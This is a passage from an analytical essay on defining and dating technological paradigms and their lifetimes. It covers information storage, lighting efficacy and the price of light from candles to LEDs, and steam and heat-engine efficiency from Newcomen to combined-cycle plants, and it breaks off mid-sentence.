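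A long wait often came before a large gain. The average step for copper and aluminium wire multiplied speed by about 12 (2.47 in natural logarithms), after an average wait of just over five years. Optical storage improved about 3.6-fold per step, but took almost eleven years between steps. Nine years into a pause, an observer might have thought either technology was finished, but would have had much better grounds for thinking so about wire, because the pause was already well past its average.

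A rough way to judge whether a plateau is long enough to be evidence that a paradigm has ended is to assume that a step is equally likely in every year, whatever has happened before. The chance that a wait exceeds t years is then exp(−t/m), where m is the mean wait, and it falls below 5% at about t = 3m. This threshold is under four years for magnetic storage, 13 years for the median technology and 32 years for optical storage. These thresholds are probably too short because nobody knows m exactly. Repeated waits also raise the chance of a false alarm. Over ten waits, a technology whose paradigm has not ended has a 40% chance of passing its 5% threshold at least once.

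A plateau that passes the threshold is only a reason to look for other evidence that the paradigm has ended, such as a known physical limit or firms closing their research programmes. If performance later takes another step, the researcher should reclassify the paradigm as ongoing and record the plateau as a wait.

### Information storage, divided four ways

Information storage, from punched cards to optical disks, shows how much the dates of a paradigm depend on the rule. Punched cards are a convenient starting point because Herman Hollerith's machines used them to count the 1890 US census. Sood and colleagues, whose record ends in 2009, date magnetic storage from 1937 and optical storage from 1982. But commercial computers first used magnetic tape in 1951, with the UNIVAC, and IBM introduced the first commercial disk drive in 1956.

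Grouping storage technologies by scientific principle gives three paradigms, which are cards, magnetic storage and optical storage. Tape and disks belong together because both store data by magnetising a surface. Cards last 47 years, until magnetic storage appears, and magnetic storage lasts 45 years, until optical storage appears.

Tushman and Anderson's cycle would probably give four paradigms, because a disk drive can reach any piece of data almost at once while a tape has to wind to it, and each device later developed its own standard designs. If the tape paradigm starts with the first commercial computer tape, cards last 61 years and tape lasts just five before disks arrive, although firms went on using and improving tape for decades. These dates would move again if each paradigm started only when its dominant design settled. Disk drives, for example, might then start in 1973, when IBM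 introduced the sealed "Winchester" design that later drives used.

A single break in the slope gives two eras, regardless of how the devices changed, and the lengths of those eras depend on the fitted date of the break. If the break is at 1945, roughly where Nordhaus put one for computing speed, the first era lasted 55 years and the second has lasted at least 64. Moving the break by a decade would make one era ten years longer and the other ten years shorter.

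If a new paradigm begins only when the market leader changes, punched cards, tape and disk may all belong to one paradigm. Hollerith's company became part of the firm later named IBM, which dominated punched cards and then led in tape and disk storage, at least into the early 1980s.

| Rule | Paradigms | Boundaries | Lengths in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific principle | 3 | 1937, 1982 | 47, 45, 27+ |
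| Discontinuity and dominant design | 4 | 1951, 1956, 1982 | 61, 5, 26, 27+ |
| One break in the slope | 2 | 1945 (borrowed from computing) | 55, 64+ |
| Market leader | 1 | None by 1982 | 92+ |

The lengths in the first two rows are introduction gaps, except for the last figure in each, which is censored because optical disks had no successor on this list. Magnetic storage lasted much longer than its gap and was still improving in 2009, 72 years after it entered the market.

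I would use changes in scientific principle to mark the boundaries in a list of lifetimes, because two researchers with the same technical history can usually agree on them and the boundaries do not move when someone adds ten more years of data. Statistical breaks are a useful check, especially when they fall near a change of principle dated independently. Changes of market leader, like crossovers, belong in a separate column because they measure how a succession went, not when the new paradigm began.

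Defining paradigms by principle still leaves open which principles to count. Sood and Tellis list nine for computer memory, but four of them (vacuum tubes, electrostatic tubes, acoustic delay lines and the transistor memory they describe) lose their contents when the power goes off, so they do a different job from a punch card. The three-paradigm list also leaves out later arrivals in the data of Sood and colleagues: magneto-optical disks in 1986, and holographic and semiconductor storage in 2002. Adding these would cut the average introduction gap from 46 years to 22 without changing the dates for cards, magnetic storage or optical disks. Forecasters should count every principle if they want to know when a rival will first appear, but only those that went on to lead if they want to know when a successor will take the lead.

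## Lighting from candles to LEDs

Lighting is a good first case because every lamp produces the same thing, visible light, which is measured in lumens. A candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700, so the bulb produces about 11.7 lumens for each watt it consumes. Sood and colleagues used this ratio, called luminous efficacy, to compare lighting technologies from tallow candles to LEDs.

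Efficacy doesn't account for the price of energy, so an efficient lamp that runs on expensive energy can cost more to use than an inefficient one that runs on cheap fuel. Economists have reconstructed both the efficacy and the cost of lighting.

### Two histories of the price of light

William Nordhaus doubted that official price indexes capture the gains from new products. An index that follows the price of candles, then gas, then electricity misses most of the improvement in lighting, because households use all three for light. His 1994 paper, *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, therefore estimates the price of light itself. The final version appeared in a book in 1996.

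He tested the oldest light sources himself, experimenting with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters, as BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts. His figure for an open fire, reproduced in HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, was 0.00235 lumens per watt. He calculated the price of light by dividing the price of a fuel by the efficacy of the lamp, and also expressed it in hours of work. Our World in Data's copy of this labour series has only nine dates between 1800 and 1992. He concluded that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

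Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson applied the method to Britain. *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (2005) covers seven centuries, and *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012) revises the figures from 1711 onwards. Fouquet and Pearson took candle prices from the accounts of institutions such as Eton College and the Navy, gas prices from company records that begin in 1823, and electricity prices from 1898. They then estimated the share of each fuel used for lighting. For gas, this fell from 91% in 1900 to 50% in 1930, as households turned to gas for other purposes. They combined the lamps in use into a single average, using a simple model of how quickly each generation of lamps replaced the last.

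In 1800, lighting fuel cost 25 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2000 prices, and the average lamp produced 36 lumen-hours from each kilowatt-hour (0.036 lumens per watt). A million lumen-hours, which a 60-watt bulb gives off in about 1,400 hours, therefore cost about £6,900. The published figures are £6,630 for 1800 and £1.70 for 2000.

Nordhaus lists the efficacy of individual lamps, while Fouquet and Pearson average over the lamps that people in Britain used. Nordhaus's list is better for dating crossovers, because a new lamp appears in it as soon as someone has tested one. The British average shows when people switched. The two sources are not independent, because Fouquet and Pearson's efficacies rest on Nordhaus's estimates, as Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008) point out in *The World's Appetite for Light*. They replaced the British figure for 2000, 25 lumens per watt, with 54, because the original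 seemed to describe filament bulbs and overlook the fluorescent and discharge lamps in use by then.

The British price estimates for some years are unreliable. The 2005 paper puts the price of a million lumen-hours in 1850 at £1,175 and the 2012 paper at £2,600. In the 2005 figures, the price fell faster before 1850 (3.5% a year) than between 1850 and 1900 (2.9%), but in the 2012 figures it fell more slowly before 1850 (2.2%) than after (4.7%). The 2005 figures for 1900 are also inconsistent, since a fuel price of 6 pence and an efficacy of 0.5 lumens per watt imply £120 per million lumen-hours, but the listed price is £276. An efficacy of 0.24, the value implied by the data in Tsao and colleagues' paper for that year, would give £250. Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to look at changes over several decades and ignore single years.

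In both versions, the price fell fastest between 1900 and 1950, by 5% to 7% a year. Better lamps also mattered more than cheaper fuel in both. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes the fall since 1300 to a 10-fold decline in the price of fuel and electricity and a nearly 1,400-fold rise in efficiency.

### Flames

In a candle, heat from the flame melts the tallow or wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and its vapour burns. Most of the light comes from soot glowing in the flame. Oil lamps, gas jets and kerosene lamps produce light in the same way, so if paradigms were defined strictly by working principle, all of these would belong to a single paradigm that began in prehistory. Histories of lighting usually separate them by fuel.

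Tallow candles hardly improved. Nordhaus puts them at about 0.076 lumens per watt in both 1800 and 1830. Oil lamps did better. Fevereiro writes in *Technology Meets Art* that a new class of lamps began to replace candles and the traditional oil lamp at the end of the eighteenth century. Aimé Argand's design of the 1780s, for example, drew air through a hollow wick and a glass chimney, which made the flame hotter and brighter. Nordhaus puts whale-oil lamps of the early nineteenth century at about 0.13 lumens per watt.

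Gas lamps drew their fuel from pipes under the streets instead of storing it. Gasworks made the gas by heating coal in closed vessels, then cooled and cleaned it. A London company began to supply the public in 1812. Nordhaus estimates that gas lamps produced about 0.13 lumens per watt in 1827 and 0.25 around 1880, an improvement of only 1.2% a year. Yet gas took over quickly in Britain. By 1823 every town with more than 50,000 people had a supplier, and by 1829 there were 200 suppliers. Fouquet and Pearson date the transition from tallow to gas between the 1810s and about 1850. Gas lamps were about twice as efficient as candles from the start, and the price of gas fell for the rest of the century.

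Kerosene, a liquid fuel refined from coal or petroleum, arrived in the 1850s. In Nordhaus's list its efficacy rises from about 0.08 lumens per watt in 1855 to 0.16 around 1880, or 2.8% a year, but never matches that of gas. Kerosene lamps were portable, though, and needed no pipes. The cost of pipes kept many British households from using gas until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. Even so, kerosene took fifty years to reach its peak share of Britain's light, which was no more than a fifth. Hannah's *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900* ranks the kerosene lamp as the most important modern source of light in the world that year, with gas ahead in Paris and London. Any date for the dominance of gas therefore applies only to particular places.

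### The gas mantle

In 1879 Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical filament lamp. Three years later the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach found that compounds of certain rare-earth elements glow brightly when heated. According to *A brief history of lighting* in Optics & Photonics News, he soaked a fabric web in a solution of their salts and fitted it over a gas flame. The fabric burned away and left a fragile oxide skeleton, called a mantle, which gave far more light than the glowing soot in the flame. In Nordhaus's list, the efficiency of gas lighting rises from about 0.25 lumens per watt around 1880 to 0.59 around 1890 and 0.87 in 1916. It improved by almost 9% a year in the 1880s, seven times the rate of the previous half-century.

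It is more useful to treat the mantle as an improvement to gas lighting than as a new paradigm. Although its light no longer came from soot, it used the same gas, pipes and fittings, and the same firms sold it. On this view, gas lighting was about seventy years old when its fastest gains began, and extrapolating from its record in 1880 would have badly underestimated them.

Fouquet and Pearson describe the mantle as the gas industry's reaction to the threat from electricity. The timing fits, but Welsbach was a chemist studying rare earths in Vienna, so the threat probably explains why gas companies adopted the mantle better than it explains the discovery. The mantle's effect on the succession is easier to establish. If households compare only running costs, electric light is cheaper when

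p_e / p_g < η_e / η_g

where p is the price of a kilowatt-hour and η is efficacy, for electricity (e) and gas (g). In the early 1880s, Edison's lamp produced 2.6 lumens per watt against 0.25 for gas, so electricity could cost up to 10.6 times as much as gas and still give cheaper light. By 1900, carbon filaments had improved to 3.7, but with mantles at 0.59 the permissible ratio had fallen to 6.3. Tungsten filaments raised it to 13.6 by about 1920.

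In total, the mantle made gas lighting 3.5 times as efficient, equal to about 24 years of progress at 5.3% a year, the rate at which the price of light fell in Britain between 1900 and 1950 on the later figures. Electric light became cheaper than gas light only in the 1920s, more than forty years after the filament lamp went on sale, although the first bulbs sold already had a higher efficacy than gas light.

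### Filaments and fluorescent tubes

A hotter filament emits a larger share of its radiation as visible light, so progress depended on materials that could survive higher temperatures. Edison's carbon filaments evaporated if he ran them too hot. Tungsten, which melts at over 3,400°C, allowed much hotter filaments. In Nordhaus's figures, efficiency rose from 3.7 lumens per watt in 1900 to 11.8 in 1920, or 5.8% a year, but reached only 14.2 by 1990, or 0.3% a year.

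By a threshold of 3% a year, low enough for a slow field like lighting, the filament lamp improved quickly for twenty years, from 1900 to 1920. It then remained the usual household lamp for most of a century. In 2010, Sood and Tellis noted that filament lamps still dominated sales, though other technologies had long since overtaken them in performance.

A fluorescent tube contains mercury vapour at low pressure. A current excites the mercury atoms, which emit ultraviolet light, and a powder on the inside of the glass turns it into visible light. Nothing has to be white-hot, so the tube loses much less energy as heat than a filament bulb does. General Electric began selling tubes in 1938, at roughly 35 lumens per watt, about three times the efficiency of a filament bulb. The best tubes reached about 100 lumens per watt in the 1990s, an average gain of 1.8% a year. Fluorescent lighting therefore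 had no run of fast gains by the 3% threshold, and its lead came from its high initial efficiency. A 15-watt compact fluorescent bulb gives about 800 lumens, or 53 per watt, but Fouquet and Pearson observed in 2012 that consumers had adopted compact bulbs more slowly than expected.

The estimates that Sood and colleagues obtained for lighting with their step-and-wait model show how uneven this progress was:

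| Technology | Introduced | Mean wait between steps | Mean step | Yearly gain (exponential fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 1879 | 19.73 years | 12% | 2% |
| Arc discharge | 1908 | 10.11 years | 11% | 3% |
| Gas discharge | 1932 | 14.02 years | 31% | 2% |
| LED | 1965 | 3.63 years | 40% | 13% |
| Microwave discharge | 1989 | 6.98 years | 40% | 1% |

In an arc lamp, current jumps a gap between two electrodes. Gas-discharge lamps include fluorescent tubes, although the 1932 date fits the first sodium street lamps better. Microwave lamps, which are rare, excite a gas in a sealed bulb without electrodes.

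At the average rate of one 12% step every 19.73 years, the filament lamp would have improved about 1.8-fold between 1883 and 1990, but Nordhaus's figures rise more than fivefold. The mean wait describes the filament fairly well after 1920 but poorly in the twenty years before. It also would not have helped anyone recognize the end in time. If a plateau becomes convincing after three times the mean wait, as in the rough rule for steps that arrive at random, an observer who saw no real progress after 1920 would have had to wait until 1979 to declare the filament finished, when fluorescent tubes had already been on sale for four decades.

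Gas discharge shows the opposite risk, mistaking a long pause for the end of a technology. According to Sood and Tellis, it stagnated for almost twenty years and lost the lead to arc discharge, then regained it with a large improvement. If the mean wait between improvements is 14 years, a wait has about a 24% chance of lasting at least twenty years, even in a technology that will improve again.

### Light-emitting diodes

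In an LED, a current drives electrons across the junction between two kinds of semiconductor, where they drop to a lower energy state and release the difference as light. The colour depends on how much energy they lose. The first LEDs therefore gave light of a single colour, a dim red. Nick Holonyak made one at General Electric in 1962, and Sood and colleagues date the first commercial product to 1965. For the next three decades, manufacturers used LEDs mainly in indicator lights and displays.

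White light needed a bright blue LED, which required a different semiconductor, gallium nitride, that was very hard to grow in good crystals. Shuji Nakamura of the Japanese firm Nichia announced one in 1993, building on work by Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano. In 1996 Nichia began selling white LEDs, which combined a blue chip with a yellow phosphor and produced about 5 lumens per watt. The first LED that could compete to light a room came 31 years after the first LED on the market, and it was still less efficient than a tungsten bulb.

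The LED also improved much faster than any earlier lamp. Haitz's law, which the engineer Roland Haitz proposed in 2000, holds that the light from one LED package rises 20-fold every decade while the cost per lumen falls 10-fold. These are continuous rates of 30% and 23% a year. The 30% is close to the 36% a year in Triulzi and Magee's record of lumens per lamp, but far above Sood and colleagues' 13% a year for lumens per watt. Light output grew faster than efficacy because engineers also made packages that could take more power. Since light output is efficacy times power, rates of 30% and 13% imply that power grew at about 17% a year. A forecaster who used Haitz's law to predict electricity savings would have expected efficacy to improve more than twice as fast as it did.

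By 2016 Philips was supplying household LED bulbs in Dubai that produced about 200 lumens per watt. If white LEDs improved at a constant percentage rate from 5 lumens per watt in 1996 to 200 in 2016, they passed filament bulbs around 2002 and the best fluorescent tubes around 2012. These dates are interpolated and may be off by several years.

Tsao and colleagues cite a physical limit of 408 lumens per watt for white light that shows colours well. At 13% a year, efficacy would rise from the Dubai bulb's 200 lumens per watt to that limit in five and a half years, so the fast gains had to end by about 2022. They seem to have ended sooner. Since 2021 the European Union's top energy class for lamps has required 210 lumens per watt, only 5% more than the Dubai bulb and 51% of the limit. Lumens per dollar has no such limit, so fast gains may continue on that measure.

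Governments have helped raise LEDs' share of lighting sales. The EU phased out most filament bulbs by September 2012 and most fluorescent tubes in 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated that LEDs made up about half of household lighting sales worldwide in 2022. That is well short of the 90% that would complete a takeover, and LEDs' share of the lamps installed in buildings is lower still.

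| Light source | First sold | Lumens per watt | Run of fast gains (3% a year or more) | Crossover with successor | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallow candle | Antiquity | 0.076 (1800), 0.076 (1830) | None | By 1827, gas | Britain, until about 1850 |
| Gas | 1812 | 0.13 (1827), 0.25 (1880), 0.87 (1916) | About 1880–1890, 10 years (9%) | 1879 on efficacy, 1920s on cost, filament | Britain, about 1850 to the 1920s |
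| Kerosene | 1850s | 0.08 (1855), 0.16 (1880) | None | 1879 on efficacy, filament | Leading modern source worldwide in 1900; under a fifth of British light |
| Filament | 1879 | 2.6 (1883), 11.8 (1920), 14.2 (1990) | 1900–1920, 20 years (5.8%) | 1938, fluorescent tube | Homes, from the 1920s to about 2010 |
| Fluorescent tube | 1938 | 35 (1938), 100 (1990s) | None | About 2012, LED | Mainly offices, shops and factories |
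| LED | 1965 (white: 1996) | 5 (1996), 200 (2016), 210 (2021) | 1965 to about 2016, some 50 years (13%) | None yet | About half of household sales in 2022 |

### The gaps between introductions

Sood and colleagues' five dates (1879, 1908, 1932, 1965 and 1989) give introduction gaps of 29, 24, 33 and 24 years, with a mean of 27.5. These look like a steady rhythm, with a new principle for electric light about once a generation. But the mean of a series of gaps depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of gaps:

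mean gap = (last date − first date) / number of gaps

The mean gap here is (1989 − 1879) / 4, or 27.5 years. The three dates in the middle cancel out, so an error in any of them would not show in the mean. The 1908 date for arc lamps is doubtful because carbon arcs already lit a Paris avenue in 1878. With that date, the gaps become an irregular 1, 53, 33 and 24 years, but the mean rises only to 27.75.

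Including older light sources moves the first date back and adds more gaps. If gas is dated to 1812 and kerosene to 1857, the year Fouquet and Pearson's petroleum prices begin, there are 45 years between gas and kerosene and 22 between kerosene and the incandescent lamp. Candles have no real date of introduction, but a nominal date of 500 BC puts them more than 2,300 years before gas.

| Technologies in the list | Gaps | Mean | Median |
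|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and colleagues' five | 4 | 27.5 years | 26.5 years |
| The five, plus gas and kerosene | 6 | 29.5 years | 26.5 years |
| The five, plus gas, kerosene and candles | 7 | 355 years | 29 years |
| The five, plus compact fluorescents (1980) | 5 | 22 years | 24 years |
| Filament, fluorescent tube, LED (1965) | 2 | 43 years | 43 years |
| Filament, fluorescent tube, white LED (1996) | 2 | 58.5 years | 58.5 years |

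Including one ancient technology makes the mean useless but barely changes the median. Compact fluorescents have their own row because *Modern innovation management theory and the evolving US lighting industry* (Unger, 2011) treats them as a separate innovation. Under the rule of one principle per paradigm, they are just folded fluorescent tubes, and counting them separately shortens the mean gap by more than five years.

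The bottom two rows measure something different from the others. A new principle for making light came on sale about every 27 years, but several were never used to light ordinary rooms. Among those that were, the tube arrived 59 years after the filament lamp it could replace indoors, and the white LED arrived 58 years after the tube. Filament lamps stopped improving quickly eighteen years before the tube arrived, and the best lamp for the home hardly improved in the meantime.

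## Engines from Newcomen to the steam turbine

Thermal efficiency is the share of a fuel's heat that an engine converts into useful work. It can be used to compare all heat engines, from the pumps that drained eighteenth-century mines to modern power stations. The efficiency of the best engines has risen from about 0.5% in 1712 to more than 60% today.

### Duty and thermal efficiency

Early engineers could not measure thermal efficiency, because until the middle of the nineteenth century physicists did not know that engines convert heat into work. Mine owners bought coal by the bushel and wanted to know how much water a bushel would lift. James Watt used the term "duty" for the number of pounds of water that an engine raised one foot per bushel of coal. At a duty of 10 million, one bushel lifted 100,000 pounds of water 100 feet.

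Duty converts into thermal efficiency as follows:

efficiency = 1.356 × D / (W × H)

An engine's efficiency in percent is 100 × 1.356D / (W × H), where D is the duty in millions of foot-pounds per bushel of coal, W is the weight of a bushel in kilograms, H is the heat in a kilogram of coal in megajoules, and 1.356 is the number of joules in a foot-pound. Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004) gives a rule of thumb for average coal that each million of duty equals 0.15 percentage points of efficiency. This fits a bushel of 84 pounds (38 kg) at 24 megajoules per kilogram. But the Cornish mines that supply most of the evidence burned good Welsh coal at about 94 pounds (43 kg) to the bushel. If that coal held 32 megajoules per kilogram, each million of duty equaled only 0.10 points.

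The choice of conversion matters for the best engines. One Cornish engine reached a duty of 125 million in an 1835 trial, which is an efficiency of 19% by the first conversion and 12% by the second. All the pumping-engine efficiencies below use the second, so engines that burned poorer coal may have been up to 50% more efficient than stated.

### Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 let steam into a cylinder beneath a piston and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and a beam connected to the piston pulled the pump rod. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts the efficiency at 0.5%. Most of the steam did no work because it was used up reheating the cylinder, which the water cooled at every stroke.

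For the next half-century, builders mainly made the engine larger. Collieries had cheap coal, so they had little reason to want a more efficient one. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives their average duty as 5.59 million and the best as 7.44 million. Smeaton then built an experimental engine and varied one part at a time. His improved engine of 1772 worked on the same principle but reached 9.45 million, 27% better than the best in his survey.

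Watt found out why such adjustments could not improve the engine much further. The cylinder had to stay hot to save fuel but become cold to create a good vacuum. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769, but his first full-scale engines did not run until 1776, after John Wilkinson developed a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough.

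Watt's engines had a duty of about 18 million at first and 26 million later. In 1792 two of them reached 32 and 35 million, so the best duty had grown by about 4% a year since 1776. Ordinary engines did much worse. In 1793, according to Pole, seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged 19.6 million, hardly more than the first ones, and the average in 1798 was even lower.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

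When Watt's patent expired in 1800, the Cornish mine owners no longer had to pay him for the fuel his engines saved. They then neglected their engines, according to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001). By 1811 the average duty was around 20 million, about what it had been in 1793. In 1811 a group of mine managers responded by starting a monthly publication, Lean's Engine Reporter, which listed the design and duty of each participating engine. Its first editor was Joel Lean, himself a mine manager.

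In 1812 Richard Trevithick built the first Cornish engine. It kept Watt's condenser but used steam at high pressure, typically about 40 pounds per square inch in later engines. A valve cut off the supply early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. Each stroke therefore used less steam, and the expansion did work that would otherwise have been lost in the condenser.

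Pole reported that between 1821 and the early 1840s average duty rose from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to over 100 million. He attributed this to higher pressure, earlier cut-off, larger boilers, better insulation and many minor changes that he could not credit to particular people. Cornish engineers shared what they learned and rarely patented it, taking out fewer than 2% of the 873 British steam-engine patents of 1750 to 1852.

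Engineers elsewhere thought the figures exaggerated, and they were partly right. The Leans calculated the weight of the water from the volume of the pumps, assuming that the pumps filled completely at every stroke. Three checks found overestimates of 4%, 7.6% and 13.5%. The counter that recorded the strokes, which the Leans kept under lock, ran about 2.5% high in a four-month test. Errors of this size matter when comparing two engines, but they are too small to explain a doubling. Mine owners also saw the savings in their coal bills.

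Coverage is a more serious problem for the later years. The Reporter included 52% of the pumping engines in a list from 1834 but only 13% of those in a list from 1864. Small engines dropped out almost entirely. Duty generally rose with cylinder diameter up to about 80 inches, so the loss of small engines should have raised the reported average. The fall in average duty after the 1840s is therefore probably real.

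To find the periods of rapid change, Nuvolari divided the spread of duty among the engines by the average duty. This ratio jumps when the best engines pull ahead and falls when the others catch up. It shows three bursts of improvement, in about 1811–1818, 1826–1834 and 1838–1842. Between the first two, when little seemed to happen, engineers strengthened pump rods and other parts to withstand high pressure, and the second burst depended on this work. More than half of the Cornish engine's gains came after 1825.

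### Did Watt's patent delay progress?

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, held back the Industrial Revolution by up to two decades. Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay* quotes their claim that "innovation was stifled until his patents expired". Nuvolari also considers the patent harmful. The patent covered the condenser and engines driven by steam instead of the atmosphere. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton used it to obstruct Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 had patented an engine that expanded steam in two cylinders. One of Hornblower's engines reached 27.2 million in a trial in 1791, about as good as Watt's engines.

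Selgin and Turner reply in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that Boldrin and Levine distort the historical record. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), the two sides disagree partly about the law, with Selgin and Turner holding that an inventor could patent only a specific device, here the condenser, and not a general idea. Their *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011) adds that high-pressure steam came late for reasons other than the patent, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous, and that the patent may even have hastened its arrival. Sean Bottomley's *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (2021) uses archives to show that Boulton and Watt went to court reluctantly and were eventually willing to license their technology.

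The duty figures only weakly support the claim that Watt's patent caused a long delay. The best duty did not improve from 1792 until after 1811, and the patent was in force for only eight of those years. Trevithick introduced a high-pressure engine around 1800, as the blocking argument would predict, but it had no condenser and burned about 25% more coal than Watt's. The mills of Lancashire, where coal was cheap, mostly kept low-pressure engines until the 1840s. By 1841 the engine builder Benjamin Hick was offering them a choice between low-pressure engines that burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and high-pressure engines that burned 5. The patent had expired four decades earlier, so it cannot explain why the mills were slow to switch.

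The patent may still have done harm. Without it, Cornish engineers might have begun experimenting with expansion in the 1780s, though nobody knows how far they would have got with the boilers of the time.

### The Carnot limit

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of any heat engine has an upper limit that depends only on temperature:

limit = (T1 − T2) / T1

T1 is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and T2 the temperature at which it gives off the remaining heat, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). A Watt engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 15 °C has a limit of 85/373, or 22.8%. The Cornish engine that reached 125 million in 1835 used steam at 148 °C, which gives a limit of 133/421, or about 32%.

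The Cornish engine's limit was thus only 40% higher than that of a good Watt engine, but its duty was about four times as high. Most of the gain came from wasting less heat. Watt's engine achieved about 13% of its limit and the Cornish engine nearly 40%.

The strength of their materials limited how far Cornish engineers could improve their engines. In a boiler, steam pressure rises much faster than temperature. Heating the steam from 148 °C to 200 °C raises the Carnot limit from 32% to 39%, but it also raises the pressure from between four and five atmospheres to more than fifteen. The internal flues of Cornish boilers tended to collapse at about 50 pounds per square inch, and each sudden rush of steam jolted the piston and pump rods until something broke. By the late 1840s engineers were deliberately giving up some duty to save on repairs. One newspaper estimated that coal saved above a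 duty of 70 million cost more in breakages than it was worth.

Compound engines expand the steam in two or more cylinders in turn. The temperature in each cylinder changes less, so less steam condenses on the walls, and the force on the piston is more even. Arthur Woolf revived Hornblower's idea in 1804 and eventually beat Watt's engine on efficiency, but his engines were more expensive to build and harder to run, according to Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023). In an 1825 test, a Woolf engine and a single-cylinder engine both achieved about 42 million, so the mines chose the simpler single-cylinder engine.

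Compounding is worthwhile only above about 60 pounds per square inch, and boilers that could safely provide such pressures spread from the mid-1840s, some sixty years after Hornblower's idea. Triple-expansion engines, which became common in ships after 1881, used still higher pressures and reached an efficiency of about 20% by 1900. Efficiency had grown by only about 1.2% a year since the best Cornish engines of the 1840s.

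### Turbines and combined cycles

Charles Parsons built his first steam turbine in 1884. Steam flows through many rows of blades on a shaft, and each row uses a small part of the drop in pressure, which keeps the steam slow enough for the blades to capture its energy. Each part of the machine stays at a nearly constant temperature, so the turbine avoids the heat loss that Watt had tried to reduce. A turbine can also expand steam to a much lower pressure than a piston engine, which would need an enormous cylinder to hold the expanded steam.

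Parsons's first turbine converted only about 1.6% of the fuel's heat into work, far less than the piston engines of its day. By 1912 the best turbines reached about 25%, a gain of almost 10% a year. In 1904 the New York subway's power house filled a city block with some of the largest piston engines ever built, though turbines were already overtaking them (Technics History, *Steam Revolution*, 2024).

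Turbines also run on superheated steam, which is heated further after it leaves the boiler, so its temperature can rise without a matching rise in pressure. The metal then limits the temperature, because ordinary steels lose their strength at around 600 °C. In 1960 the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania started up with steam at about 650 °C and an efficiency of about 41%, but its operators soon had to lower the temperature. For the next two decades most new plants ran cooler and no more efficiently. The best plants that use only steam reached about 47% in the late 1990s.

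The combined-cycle plant gets past this limit by burning gas inside a gas turbine, where air flowing through channels in the blades cools them. The hottest modern machines run at about 1,600 °C. Their exhaust, at around 600 °C, then boils water for a steam turbine. If the first turbine converts a share a of the heat and the second a share b of what remains, the plant's efficiency is

a + (1 − a) × b

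With a = 40% and b = 35%, this gives 61%. A plant at Irsching in Germany reached 60.75% in 2011, and the best are now at about 64%. Makers leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapour, and counting it would lower Irsching's figure to about 55%. Early combined plants, around 1960, were about a third efficient, so efficiency has grown by little more than 1% a year.

| Engine | First used | Thermal efficiency | Run of fast gains (3% a year or more) | Slow years | Crossover with successor |
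|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 1712 | 0.5% (1712), 0.7% (1769), 0.9% (1772) | 1769–1772, 3 years (8%) | 1712–1769 | 1776, Watt |
| Watt | 1776 | 1.8% (1776), 3.5% (1792) | 1776–1792, 16 years (4%) | 1792–1811 | 1810s, Cornish |
| Cornish | 1812 | About 2% (average, 1811), 10% (best, 1840s) | 1811–1842, 31 years (3.4%) | After 1842 | 1880s, triple expansion |
| Triple expansion | 1881 | About 20% (1900) | None | Throughout | About 1904, turbine |
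| Steam turbine | 1884 | 1.6% (1884), 25% (1912), 41% (1960), 47% (late 1990s) | 1884–1912, 28 years (10%) | 1960 to about 1980 | 1980s, combined cycle; still running |
| Combined cycle | About 1960 | 33% (1960), 61% (2011), 64% (2020s) | None | Throughout, at about 1% a year | None yet; still running |

The 3% threshold is the same as for lighting. The Cornish rate compares the best engines of the early 1840s with Watt's record of 35 million, which still stood in 1811. The steam turbine paradigm counts as ongoing because combined-cycle plants use steam turbines and, according to Thermopedia, so do nearly all nuclear power stations.

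### Several paradigms or a single curve

This table treats each design as a separate paradigm. If a paradigm is instead a working principle, the table contains only two, because every engine from Newcomen's to the triple-expansion engine moves a piston and every later one turns blades.

The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti treated the whole history of engine efficiency as one process. He expressed the efficiency of the best engines as a fraction F of the theoretical maximum and plotted F/(1 − F) on a logarithmic scale, on which an S-curve becomes a straight line. Engines from the early eighteenth century to the late twentieth lay close to a single line, with no obvious break between pistons and turbines.

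| Reading | Starting dates | Lifetimes in years, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each design | 1712, 1776, 1812, 1881, 1884, 1960 | 64, 36, 69, 3, 76, 66+ |
| Piston and turbine | 1712, 1884 | 172, 142+ |
| Marchetti's single curve | 1712 | 314+ |

Each completed lifetime is measured from the introduction of one paradigm to the introduction of the next. The first reading gives an average lifetime of about 50 years, the second gives a single lifetime of 172 years, and the third gives no completed lifetimes.

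Marchetti's reading has some physical basis, since the same limit applies to all heat engines and hotter working temperatures have helped most of them. The fit is also better than one might expect. A line through just two points, Newcomen's 0.5% in 1712 and Irsching's 60.75% in 2011, with 100% as the ceiling, is

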